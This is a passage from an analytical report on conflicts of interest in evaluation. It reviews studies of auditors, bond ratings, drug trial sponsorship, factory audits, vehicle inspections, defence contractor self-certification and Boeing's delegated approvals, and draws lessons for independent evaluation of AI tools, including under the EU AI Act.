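Half of the participants in the German study used a structured method designed to reduce bias. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to their credibility ratings or their choice of evidence. A checklist that asks AI evaluators to consider both sides might be no more effective, since evaluators with a stake would still decide which evidence to include.

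### Auditors who judge a client's accounts

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half the auditors were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, a statistically significant difference. They also valued the company's accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.081).

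The auditors had only a weak stake because their client was imaginary. They also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The effect might be larger with a real client that could take its business elsewhere, but the experiment did not test this.

The study also partly tests the idea that approving someone else's figures invites more bias than producing one's own. Some auditors judged the company's figures before working out their own, and others did the reverse. The order made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because every auditor answered both questions, but it casts some doubt on the simple remedy of asking outside evaluators of AI tools to write down their own view before they read the developer's.

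In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played, for real money, the buyers and sellers of a company and the agents who advised them. Agents gave a public valuation and a private one, and earned an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Even with this bonus, the agents' private valuations matched their slanted public ones. In Gujarat, by contrast, reported pollution jumped when bonuses began. One possible reason for the difference is that Gujarat's auditors could simply take an honest reading, while the agents had already convinced themselves of their valuations.

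### Telling people about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and leaves the evaluator in place. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it could make matters worse. In their experiments, some people advised others on questions such as the value of coins in a jar, and earned more if the others guessed too high. After disclosing this, advisers could give even more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate.

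The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned people, and they may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes later work which found that people may also feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. A junior official who doubts a vendor's test results could feel the same pressure if the vendor is in the room.

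Other experiments support disclosure. As Cain and Banker recount, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and people learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advisers. Sah found that it helped in medical settings, where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so any adviser who gave a figure outside it was plainly lying. In the original experiments, the range was wide or absent, so a biased adviser could claim an honest mistake.

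Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in this dispute, but the objection is reasonable, and with it both sets of results could be right. Disclosure may help when someone can check the advice and penalise a bad adviser. If so, disclosure should work better for an AI vendor that publishes its test files than for one that publishes only a score.

### Hiding the client's identity

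Blinding means withholding information that would tell evaluators which result suits their client. If the forensic experts had not known who hired them, they would have had no side to favour. However, none of the experiments on forensic experts or auditors included a blinded group. The German participants who worked for the court had a neutral client, but they knew who it was. The experiments therefore show the harm of knowing the client, but not how well blinding works in practice.

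Otzipka and Volbert did use blinding in their own analysis. Otzipka and a second person, who did not know the study's design or hypotheses, each classified every piece of evidence by the side it favoured. They agreed well, scoring 0.775 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI developer could similarly have an outsider regrade a sample of its tool's answers without knowing which tool produced them.

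In the claims office, caseworkers from another office could grade a mixture of decisions by the tool and by people, all in the same format. They could not then recheck the tool's mistakes but not its lucky guesses. Blinding would not stop the head of the office from choosing easy files, lowering the pass mark or leaving out the nine urgent cases. Anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena did not stop developers from withholding bad results. Graders may also recognise a tool by its style. Blinding is better suited to scoring answers than to looking for faults, since a red team usually does better the more it knows about the system.

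### When the measure itself is in dispute

Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. AI evaluations rarely have a clear reference point. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluation methods as still maturing and argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluators tested. If a vendor updates its tool between the first test and the back-check, two honest evaluators could get different results.

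Some AI measures are fairly close to a pollution reading, because anyone with the claims office's files and the same version of the tool can count the urgent cases that end up in the wrong tray. A measure of whether a chatbot gave a distressed person harmful advice is more like a PCL-R score, because it depends on judgement. The forensic results suggest that bias is larger on measures that depend on judgement. According to Otzipka and Volbert, an earlier study of witness experts also found bias mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Back-checks are therefore likely to be least conclusive where bias is greatest. Bonuses for accuracy are also risky on these measures, because evaluators could earn more by guessing the back-checker's opinion than by forming their own.

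The forensic researchers had no correct score to check against, so they compared the experts with one another. In research settings, two experts who score the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Frequent gaps of six points, with the prosecution's expert higher, therefore suggested bias. Evaluators of a chatbot could likewise have several neutral people grade the same answers to measure how much they normally disagree. If the vendor's graders were consistently more generous than normal disagreement would account for, their stake would be a likely explanation.

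None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI tools, but a similar study would be fairly simple. Researchers could give evaluators the same set of chatbot answers and tell them, at random, that the vendor had hired them, that the buyer had, or nothing about the client. The third group would show how much blinding helps. Suppose the vendor's evaluators approved 29% of answers and the buyer's approved 21%, as the auditors did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level, the study would need about 460 judgements per group. That would take 46 evaluators in each group judging ten answers each, or more if some evaluators are generally stricter than others.

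## What changed when a different party paid the evaluator

Outside experiments, hardly anyone assigns payers to evaluators at random. Companies change who pays for commercial reasons, or one client pays and another doesn't, and researchers compare the results afterwards. These studies cover real clients and can draw on millions of evaluations, but they make other explanations harder to rule out, especially that the products or evaluators differed from the start.

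### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A company that issues bonds pays less interest if a rating agency thinks it is likely to repay its debts. Moody's charged investors for its ratings until 1970, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. So for four years both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

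Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before July 1974, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

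S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern suggests that the conflict of interest influenced the ratings, but the comparison with Moody's can't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, and closer contact with issuers may have corrected that.

One way to check a rating is to see whether the company later defaults. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. The study compares long and short relationships rather than different payers, and companies that stay with an agency may differ in ways the data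 don't capture.

The Progressive Policy Institute (2020), a think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings. It argues that this model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But if rating agencies had inflated every rating by one step, the order would have stayed the same. A correct order is of little use to an investor who needs to know whether a bond is safe enough to buy, or to an agency that has set a pass mark for an AI tool.

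Rating agencies paid by investors can have conflicts of interest too. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they gain if a risky, high-interest bond gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. High returns usually signal high risk, so the upgrades may have served clients who wanted to get around the capital rules. An AI buyer with a backlog to clear might likewise prefer a lenient evaluator.

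### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review by Lundh and colleagues called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The table gives risk ratios, so a figure of 1.27 means something happened 1.27 times as often in the sponsored studies.

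| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

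Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual measures of quality, such as random allocation and following patients up, and they did better on blinding. Yet their results were more favourable. This is possible because those measures cover how well researchers carried out a trial, and a sponsor can influence results in other ways. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lisa Bero and her co-authors on the review list the framing of the question, the study's design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Bero complained that no standard tool for assessing bias takes sponsorship into account.

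Withholding whole trials can produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose two drugs are equally good, so a fair trial favours each half the time. A company runs 100 flawless trials and publishes all 50 that favour its drug but only 25 of the others. Two thirds of its published trials are favourable, compared with half of everyone else's, which gives a risk ratio of 1.33. A reviewer could inspect all 75 published trials and find nothing wrong with any.

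The weakness of the Cochrane comparison is that sponsored and unsponsored studies often test different products. A company may pay for trials only when it has good reason to think its drug works, in which case favourable results would be accurate. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2012) reported on an earlier edition of the review, in which Lundh noted that when a sponsored study compared two drugs directly, the sponsor's drug usually did better. That could still be because the sponsor chose a weak drug for comparison.

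*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved (0.17 standard deviations on an average of 0.35). Its chance of being the best treatment in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

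Oostrom also found that, as suspected, companies tested more effective drugs than other funders did and chose weaker drugs for comparison. The 49% remains after removing both effects. It may still be somewhat too high, because sponsored trials tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when results can be unusually good by luck. Allowing for the drug's age reduces the effect from 0.17 to 0.14. The antidepressant trials account for most of the finding, and the effect for antipsychotic drugs alone was not statistically significant.

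The effect was 83% when Oostrom compared company-funded trials only with one another, and 39% for drug pairs that included at least one trial without company funding. This makes sense if rival companies bias results in opposite directions, each towards its own drug. Someone comparing two AI models could expect a similar gap between the two developers' own tests, and should not treat either result as neutral.

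Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and including each of them once reduced the effect by 20%. But many more are missing. Only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. If the data include only one in four of the trials that were run, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%. If each unpublished trial is instead counted four times and each published trial once, it falls by about half. Differences in dose, length and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, but that estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%.

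In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, which makes it easier to notice when results are never published. The sponsorship effect then shrank, although companies were still paying for trials. Other disclosure rules were introduced around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole change. Still, an AI developer that had to register every test before running it might produce less biased evidence than one that only found someone else to pay for its tests.

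### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often use auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not affect the comparison.

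Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who should pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence who paid. The result held when the researchers left out 751 audits in which factories might have chosen the auditor. This is therefore some of the best evidence that payment matters even when the payer has little say in choosing the evaluator.

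Its main weakness is that nobody repeated the audits, so a lower count could mean that the auditor overlooked violations or that the factory had fewer of them that year. Audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits had trapped some of them.

The same study also found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four courses were associated with as large a difference as changing the payer. A graduate degree made no significant difference. Auditors with more years at the company reported more violations, but the increase got smaller with each extra year.

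These results complicate the case for keeping the same evaluator because it knows the system. Returning auditors found slightly less than new ones, even though they should have known where to look. The researchers suggest that people keep looking for the problems they found last time and grow friendlier with managers. The study doesn't support keeping one evaluator on the team as a compromise to retain knowledge between versions of an AI tool, because it counted a visit as a repeat if even one auditor had returned.

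### Car inspectors who compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test cars for emissions. The state sets the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Garages also sell repairs, so they have a lot to gain from keeping a customer. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 testing stations. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is tiny, but other evidence suggests that competition caused it. It appeared only in cars from before 2001, for which looser rules made it easier for a mechanic to hide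 a fault by clearing the car's computer. New garages, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to nearby rivals.

For comparison, the researchers used 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police forces, universities and utilities. These stations did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. With no other station nearby, their pass rate was about 4.3 percentage points lower than that of public garages, after allowing for model, age and mileage. The first-party evaluation was apparently tougher than the third-party one. A police force that has to keep its cars running may want to know about faults, whereas a garage wants a happy customer. Police cars may also be driven harder, which could lower their pass rate.

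Studies of places that already have many garages may understate the effect of competition. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) examined more than 15 million inspections of older cars in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each local market. About half of the markets had only one company. When a competitor entered, existing stations became nearly ten percentage points more likely to pass a car on the combined emissions and safety inspection. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the rejection rate.

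The rise was largest where a company had previously had no competitors, and further competitors made little difference. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they also found almost no effect. The small American figures may therefore come from markets where most garages were already lenient.

The government usually added competitors where the number of cars was growing, rather than at random, and newer or better-maintained cars might have moved into those places. To guard against this, the researchers compared the same cars and the same companies over time. They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived, which would be surprising if the cars had really become cleaner. Accident rates did not change, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to repair bad brakes.

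Tightening the standard may achieve less than expected if inspectors still depend on customers. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after one state lowered its emissions limits.

### Choosing the evaluator without paying

The effects in these studies are in the same direction as those in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors under the old system reported compliance 1.27 times as often as those under the new one. That ratio happens to match Cochrane's for drug trials and is larger than the difference in the factory audits. But Gujarat's reform also assigned auditors at random and checked their work. In the studies of bonds and drugs, too, the payer has other powers. A bond issuer who pays can threaten to leave, and a drug company that pays usually controls the trial's design and publication.

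In Chile, drivers paid the car inspection station in every market, but stations failed more cars where drivers had no choice of company. Removing choice therefore made a difference even though drivers still paid. The factory audits suggest that payment can also matter when the client has little choice, although the effect there was much smaller. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the audits count violations per factory and the inspections count failed cars.

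Changing only who pays would still allow evaluator shopping, in which a client seeks an evaluator likely to give a good result. For example, a charity might pay for the claims office's next trial while the head of the office picks the consultancy. One candidate tests the tool on files drawn at random, while another accepts only clean digital files, on which the tool does much better. Both report their results honestly, and neither depends on the office for money, but the head can still get a passing result by picking the second.

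Clients can shop for a lenient evaluator before or after a test. A driver whose car fails can take it to another garage, and a rule requiring every result to be recorded would expose this. A client who goes straight to an evaluator known for leniency is harder to catch, because there is only one result to record. In Chile, pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before a competitor opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for leniency in advance.

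Adding evaluators can make the conflict of interest worse. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* lists competition among monitors as one of the conditions that tend to make them lenient. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn which found that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Kalkar and colleagues observe that AI evaluators are scarce and that developers still often choose and pay them. Training more evaluators would add capacity, but it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

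Barahona and colleagues propose giving each local market to a single company, which would compete for the contract but not for individual drivers. They found no evidence that competition had improved cleanliness or other aspects of service, although inspections became 26% shorter, either because stations worked faster or because they took less care. Relying on a single evaluator is riskier for AI tools than for cars, because the evaluation methods are less settled and no other evaluator's results would reveal what it missed.

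Their alternative is to keep several companies but assign each driver to one. Drivers could switch only by paying a tax or trading places with another driver. A public body could similarly assign AI developers to qualified evaluators, which would go further than the standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues propose to prevent shopping for evaluators. Assignment also requires that clients cannot avoid a strict evaluator by skipping the test, which is true of car inspections but not of voluntary AI evaluations.

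## Self-certification compared with outside checks

Many regulators don't require an outside evaluator. Under self-certification, the maker or user of a product checks it, declares that it meets the rules and may face penalties if the declaration is false. The regulator usually sets the pass mark, but the company decides who runs the test and sees the results before anyone else. American defence contractors score their own computer security this way. Employees of aircraft makers approve parts of their company's designs on the government's behalf, and the European Union will let most developers of high-risk AI assess their own systems.

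### How contractors score their own security

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Many of these companies hold government information that is sensitive but not classified. Those that do must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

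Contractors start from 110, the score for meeting every requirement. They subtract five points for each gap that could lead to a serious breach, three for a gap with a more confined effect and one for a minor gap. A contractor with two five-point gaps and four one-point gaps would score 96, and the lowest possible score is −203. DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's team of security assessors, explained in a presentation that a half-finished safeguard earns almost no credit. The team also described two kinds of government assessment. In the first, officials review documents and discuss them with the contractor. In the second, more thorough kind, they also watch the safeguards at work. The consultancy ITG notes that self-assessments carry a low level of confidence because contractors score themselves.

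Contractors can admit to gaps, since the reporting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) ask for the date by which they expect to reach a score of 110. In a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026, the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). But only 65% were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89%. The survey came from CyberSheath, which helps contractors comply and so gains when they doubt their scores. Confidence may also have fallen because compulsory outside checks were due to begin in November 2026, which could have led contractors to look at their scores more critically.

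### What outside assessors found

For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen had an expired contract or held no sensitive information on their own networks. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies, including weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. Contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

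The auditors did not choose the nine contractors at random. If they had, and had found weaknesses at every one, they could have been 95% confident that at least 72% of such contractors had weaknesses (0.72⁹ is about 0.05). The audit also found weak security rather than false scores, because contractors did not have to file scores until late 2020.

Later checks had similar results. A 2022 audit found that all ten research contractors it covered were breaking the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments*, listed the ten requirements that contractors most often failed when government assessors visited. The first was the use of officially validated encryption, which a contractor could honestly get wrong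 by using good software that nobody had validated. The second was multifactor authentication, where a mistake is harder to excuse.

The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which it simplified in 2024. For most contractors, the programme changed who checks that they meet the requirements, but not the requirements themselves.

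| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical sensitive information | 134 | The government, every three years |

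Some contractors hired outside firms to assess them before they had to. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, only 63% of those that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, though 97% had paid for help to prepare. Contractors that volunteer are probably better prepared than the rest, so companies that wait until they have to may fail the first attempt more often.

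The outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, because contractors choose and pay them, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. The Pentagon's vetting of assessors has also been weak. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had not properly implemented its procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). In its *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025), the office warned that unqualified assessors could let contractors win work without the required protections.

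### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the official figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted these facts when it agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

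A score of 104 means that the company had lost six points, so it was claiming to have missed at most six requirements. At −142 it had lost 252 points, and because no requirement is worth more than five, at least 51 of the 110 were unmet. Disagreement over how to read a few requirements can't explain a gap that large. MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any point from January 2018 to February 2023, though its security might also have got worse in the 18 months between the two scores.

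The consultant's test was independent enough to produce a very different score, but this did not help the Pentagon because MORSECORP still decided what to report. Drug companies that leave unfavourable trials unpublished use the same power. Requiring contractors to hire an outside evaluator would not have solved the problem unless the evaluator also had to send the result to the government.

The company's head of security sued in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of the money. The share was $851,000 in this case. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update the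 score it gave itself after an outsider gave it a lower one.

The case shows that a very large error could stay on the official record for 29 months, but it doesn't show how common inflated scores are. It was the ninth settlement under a programme against cybersecurity fraud that the Justice Department started in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Nine enforcement cases are not a random sample, because prosecutors need a tip-off, good evidence and a company able to pay.

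### The suspension of outside certification

Outside assessments were due to become a condition of many new contracts on 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it had suspended the requirement. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will check a selection of them. High costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" were driving small companies out of the market, according to the official memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026).

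Outside assessment is only part of the cost of complying. CSIS reports a Pentagon estimate that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The government's Small Business Administration puts the total cost of complying as high as $594,000, but that includes security that contractors had already promised to install. The assessor's fee is about 5% of that total. If outside assessments were abolished, a company would therefore save most of the money only if it also left out the security.

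The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. CSIS counted 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the firms, reported more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors by August 2026. GAO had warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage and that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, supported the suspension. The Cyber AB opposed it and argued that self-assessment had failed even with the threat of prosecution. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it also said its own self-assessments had lacked rigour, partly because IT staff who report gaps to their managers may appear to be admitting to poor work. Staff at the claims office could have the same worry about reporting nine misplaced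 urgent files to the head of the office.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that more than half of respondents to a public consultation favoured the pause. She also acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules. In late October, a task force set out short- and medium-term steps, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. The options included a narrower restart of outside assessments, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems, but the department had not approved any of them.

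### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its work to people outside the agency. Since 2009, Boeing has held an authorisation that allows selected employees to approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries, but they have a formal duty to the regulator, which a defence contractor's IT staff do not. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

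Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee published its findings in September 2020, citing a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

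The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important test results. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

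Withheld information also distorted decisions the FAA had kept for itself. One of its groups decided how much training pilots needed to fly the new aircraft. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived this group about MCAS, which the group then left out of its report. Taking back delegated work would not have prevented this unless the FAA also had a way to find out what Boeing knew. An international panel of aviation regulators similarly concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

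Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegated employee and give them advisers within the agency, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. But the reforms left these employees on the manufacturer's payroll. A panel of experts appointed under the new law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to protect it better, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs.

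The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and inspected each new aircraft itself. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, and from 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This could provide unusually good evidence on self-certification, because aircraft finished in one week should be much like those finished in the next. If inspectors consistently recorded fewer faults in Boeing's weeks, the difference would probably be due to who was inspecting, provided that Boeing had not moved difficult aircraft between weeks.

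The 737 MAX crashes show that a formal duty to the regulator was not enough to get a known danger reported. But this is a single case, which investigators chose because it went badly wrong, and airline travel became much safer in the decades when the FAA expanded delegation. The crashes therefore don't show that government engineers would have done better overall.

### Who assesses high-risk AI in the European Union

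The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two main procedures for checking high-risk systems before they go on sale. Under the first, internal control (Annex VI), the provider, usually the developer, checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Under the second (Annex VII), a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority, examines the quality management and the documents. The notified body can demand more tests, or run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

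| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as some face recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems that don't fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing | The provider |
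| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often a notified body |

A tool that helped a European agency decide who receives disability benefits would therefore need only its provider's own assessment. The provider may even decide that its tool is not high-risk, if the tool performs a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that sorts incoming documents into categories. The vendor of the claims office's tool could argue that its software does this, although a misfiled claim can delay someone's payment. The vendor would have to document its reasons, but nobody else would have to agree before the tool went on sale.

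Where the law requires a notified body, the provider usually chooses which one. It must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another, which limits evaluator shopping, but it can still go straight to a lenient assessor. The preamble's reason for limiting the use of notified bodies is that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the different risks of AI. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. Some American states have considered compulsory audits of AI.

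The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, providers don't have to complete either procedure as of December 2026, so there are no compulsory self-assessments to compare with an outsider's findings. Once the rules apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

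### Whether audits and penalties can replace separation

Self-certification uses insiders' knowledge and avoids the wait for an outside assessor. There are about 200,000 defence suppliers and little more than 1,100 certified assessors, so the Pentagon could not send an outsider to every company even with unlimited money. Companies also have a reason to be honest if they can lose more from a false statement than they gain.

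That reason is stronger when the chance of getting caught is higher. Suppose a contractor would save $500,000 by falsely claiming to have installed security, and the penalty is $4.6 million, as in the MORSECORP settlement. A contractor that cares only about money will be honest if the chance of paying the penalty is above 500,000/4,600,000, or about 11%.

The actual chance seems to be much lower. If one in ten of the 12,075 contractors in the 2019 audit's list had overstated their security, that would be about 1,200 contractors. Even if all nine settlements came from this group, fewer than 1% of them would have paid. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter the contractor, and a penalty that large would bankrupt many small companies. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the calculation probably understates the deterrent because companies also risk losing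 contracts and their reputation. But the deterrent would have to be more than ten times stronger than calculated for the threat of a penalty to work on its own.

More frequent checks would allow smaller penalties. If the Pentagon checked one contractor in five, the same share as Gujarat's back-checks, and those checks always caught false scores, a penalty of just over $2.5 million would be enough.

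Penalties also do little about unconscious bias. The False Claims Act covers false claims that a company makes knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes, such as counting a half-finished safeguard as complete. A back-check would still find such a mistake. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which about $244 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing agreed to pay only after the crashes, which is too late for any product whose failures can't be undone.

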